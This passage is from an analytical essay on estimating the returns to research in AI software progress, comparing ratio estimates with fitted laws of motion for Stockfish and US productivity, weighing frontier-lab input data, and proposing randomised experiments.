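The ratio estimate is therefore too high when progress is slowing and too low when it is speeding up. For Stockfish, λ g_R is 0.392 × 0.23 = 0.09 and β g_A is 0.476 × 0.55 = 0.26, so the fitted law implies a slowdown of 0.17 a year. Dividing that by β g_R, which is 0.11, gives an error of about 1.57, which is the difference between the ratio estimate of 2.39 and the fitted λ/β of 0.82. For US productivity, the implied slowdown is only 0.008 a year and the error is 0.03.

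In other words, testing effort that grows by 0.23 a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 0.19 a year with these exponents. Stockfish improved much faster than that, which the law can explain only if the program was still benefiting from an early period when improvements were easy to find. (Real progress is noisy, so some of the gap may be luck. The jump of 2020 raised average growth too.)

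Such a head start wears off faster when λ is larger. Near the balanced path, the gap between actual and sustainable growth halves every ln 2/(λ g_R) years. This halving time is 7.7 years for Stockfish, whose record covers about a decade, and 10 years for US productivity, whose record covers 66 years. Erdil and colleagues prove that if research inputs rise steadily, the ratio estimate approaches the r that fits the data as λ becomes very large.

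Better intervals can't fix this. Suppose each of Stockfish's growth rates had a standard error of 25%, as in the main worked example. The delta interval around 2.4 would be 0.73 to 4.05, which includes 0.825, but only because the delta method sets the lower limit too low. Fieller's interval would be 1.10 to 5.19, which excludes both 0.825 and the threshold of 1. With standard errors of 10%, it would narrow to 1.80 to 3.17. More data would narrow the interval around g_A/g_R rather than r, so its coverage of r would fall towards zero even though its coverage of g_A/g_R stayed at 95%.

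The repair is a different estimator. Erdil and colleagues solve the law exactly and show that, for efficiency levels A₀, A₁ and A₂ at three dates,

((A₂/A₀)^β − 1) / ((A₁/A₀)^β − 1) = (total of I^λ from date 0 to date 2) / (total of I^λ from date 0 to date 1)

An analyst who knows λ can solve this for β. Suppose λ is 1 and research effort doubles every five years, so that total effort over ten years is three times the total over the first five. Suppose also that efficiency rises from 1 to 4 in the first five years and to 10 by year ten. Then β and r are both 1, because (10 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 3. Dividing the ten-year growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives ln 10/ln 4 = 1.66 instead, because this calculation doesn't use the fact that efficiency quadrupled in the first five years and grew by a factor of only 2.5 in the next five.

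The fitted value of 0.825 is also only an estimate. It relies on the same law of motion and on a λ whose standard error may be too small. But the fit uses how progress changed within the period, which a ratio of two averages can't take into account.

### Frontier AI: growth rates without a fit

Nobody has a record like Stockfish's for the systems that matter most, so estimates for frontier AI still rely heavily on dividing growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures. For pretraining, they cite work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that puts efficiency growth at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale. Total staff at the leading laboratories has grown by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. If staff were the only research input, these figures would give four values of r:

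| | Staff doubles each year | Staff triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 1.32 | 0.83 |

The range from 0.37 to 1.32 has no coverage rate, so it is not a confidence interval. The figures of 1.5 and 2.5 describe progress at different scales, rather than the error bounds of a single measurement, and the analyst has to decide which scale is relevant.

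The threshold of 1 applies when compute is fixed, but developers achieved the frontier figure while compute was growing quickly, which complicates that decision. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could mislead with an extreme version of their model, in which better algorithms improve capabilities only up to a limit set by the available compute, so progress stops when compute stops growing. Their more hopeful explanation is that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to have more compute. The small-scale figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

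Staff are not the only input, however. In symbols, the spending-weighted average that Cunningham and colleagues use for research growth is

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

where L is staff, E is compute for experiments, K is compute for AI researchers, and each S is a share of spending. These shares are the right weights if companies minimise costs. A company that does so keeps shifting money towards whichever input adds the most research per dollar, until each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. If companies allocate money badly, the shares show only what their managers believe.

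Cunningham and colleagues derive a ratio of 1 by assuming that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, but other plausible inputs give a different ratio. They cite estimates that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model and that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. If experimental compute grew at that rate and accounted for the other two-thirds of spending, g_R would be between 1.03 and 1.16. With the same two efficiency figures, r would then be between 0.35 and 0.89, so including compute removes every value above 1.

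The third input could matter even more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a growth rate of at least 9.2 a year in log units, so even a small spending share, S_K, has a large effect on the ratio. If the other inputs tripled each year, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.93 with an S_K of 1%, and to 0.73 with an S_K of 5%. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out of their calculation, partly because they think its share is still low and partly because their efficiency figure dates from 2024, before the surge.

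Balanced growth is in one way a safer assumption here than for chess, because research inputs at the frontier grow so fast that any early lead over the balanced path should shrink quickly. If inputs triple each year, the gap halves every 0.6 years when λ is 1, and every 1.6 years with Stockfish's λ. But a 100-fold increase in six months does not meet the formula's requirement of steady growth.

### Whether the denominator is weak or disputed

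The frontier denominator is statistically strong. If the range of 2 to 3 times a year for staff growth were a 95% interval, g_L would be almost 9 standard errors from zero. Fieller's method and the delta method on ln r would then give nearly the same interval, and the Fieller set would be bounded.

Analysts disagree about what to count, and that choice affects r more than the choice of interval method does. Research staff may be growing by only about 0.21 a year across the whole sector, compared with 0.69 to 1.10 at the leading laboratories. Erdil and colleagues explain that such gaps are common in young fields because a narrow measure starts from a small base and so grows much faster than a broad one. They suggest that any serious measure of research should at least pass a test of λ = 0, but add that in practice often none does. Analysts can't run this test for frontier AI because they have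 average growth rates instead of a time series.

The numerator, efficiency growth, is at least as contentious as g_R. In Tadepalli's simulation, learning efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11% for g_R. The 11% is probably too low because his range for g_R leaves out the sector-wide figure, but the 45% reflects estimates of efficiency growth that differ by a factor of ten.

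A conclusion can still hold despite this much disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, before full automation. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that, if r is 1, progress sustains itself when each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain. They consider that reported gain very likely too high.

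The required increase is inversely proportional to r. It falls from 42% to 12% as r rises across the staff-only range of 0.37 to 1.32, so 9% is too little anywhere in that range. It would be enough only if r were about 1.8 or higher. This assumes the 9% is constant, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

### Flawed data and the case for experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced some of the published estimates of r, argue that more analysis of the existing data will not settle the question. Counts of research papers miss ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. Figures from the laboratories miss academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower g_R and raise r. For output, there is usually only one average growth rate, although growth may have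 accelerated with reasoning models.

They are equally critical of the law of motion. It was designed for economies where research grows a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes.

Their estimates show that one modelling choice can matter more than the confidence interval. For language models, Tadepalli lists their central estimate as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. Their figures for OpenAI suggest that experimental compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. If so, and if compute stops growing while AI systems multiply, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only a third of a doubling in the simplest model of this kind (Cobb–Douglas, in which each input's contribution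 is a fixed exponent). The quantity that must exceed 1 is then r/3, so the same data and sampling error give an estimate of 0.63 and a range of 0.36 to 1.07.

This is why Ho and Whitfill want experiments. One would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much software progress they make. Others would test how much progress comes from better data, and whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomise both staff and compute across teams. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and propose cheaper substitutes, such as using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

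Experiments would help with the problems in both fits above. In the US data, research and productivity rose together so closely that the fit could not separate λ from β. In the chess data, effort may have responded to progress. Assigning effort at random removes both problems and allows λ to be measured directly. β is harder to measure this way because ideas become harder to find over years, not during a trial, but a known λ makes historical data much more useful. In the reconstruction for US productivity, fixing λ narrowed the interval from [−0.46, 0.34] to [0.17, 0.34].

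The main obstacle is that testing whether an algorithm helps in a frontier training run requires enough compute for such a run, which only a few companies have. Smaller experiments would be informative only if their results carried over to the frontier, and the gap between efficiency growth of 1.5 and 2.5 times a year is a reason to doubt that they would.
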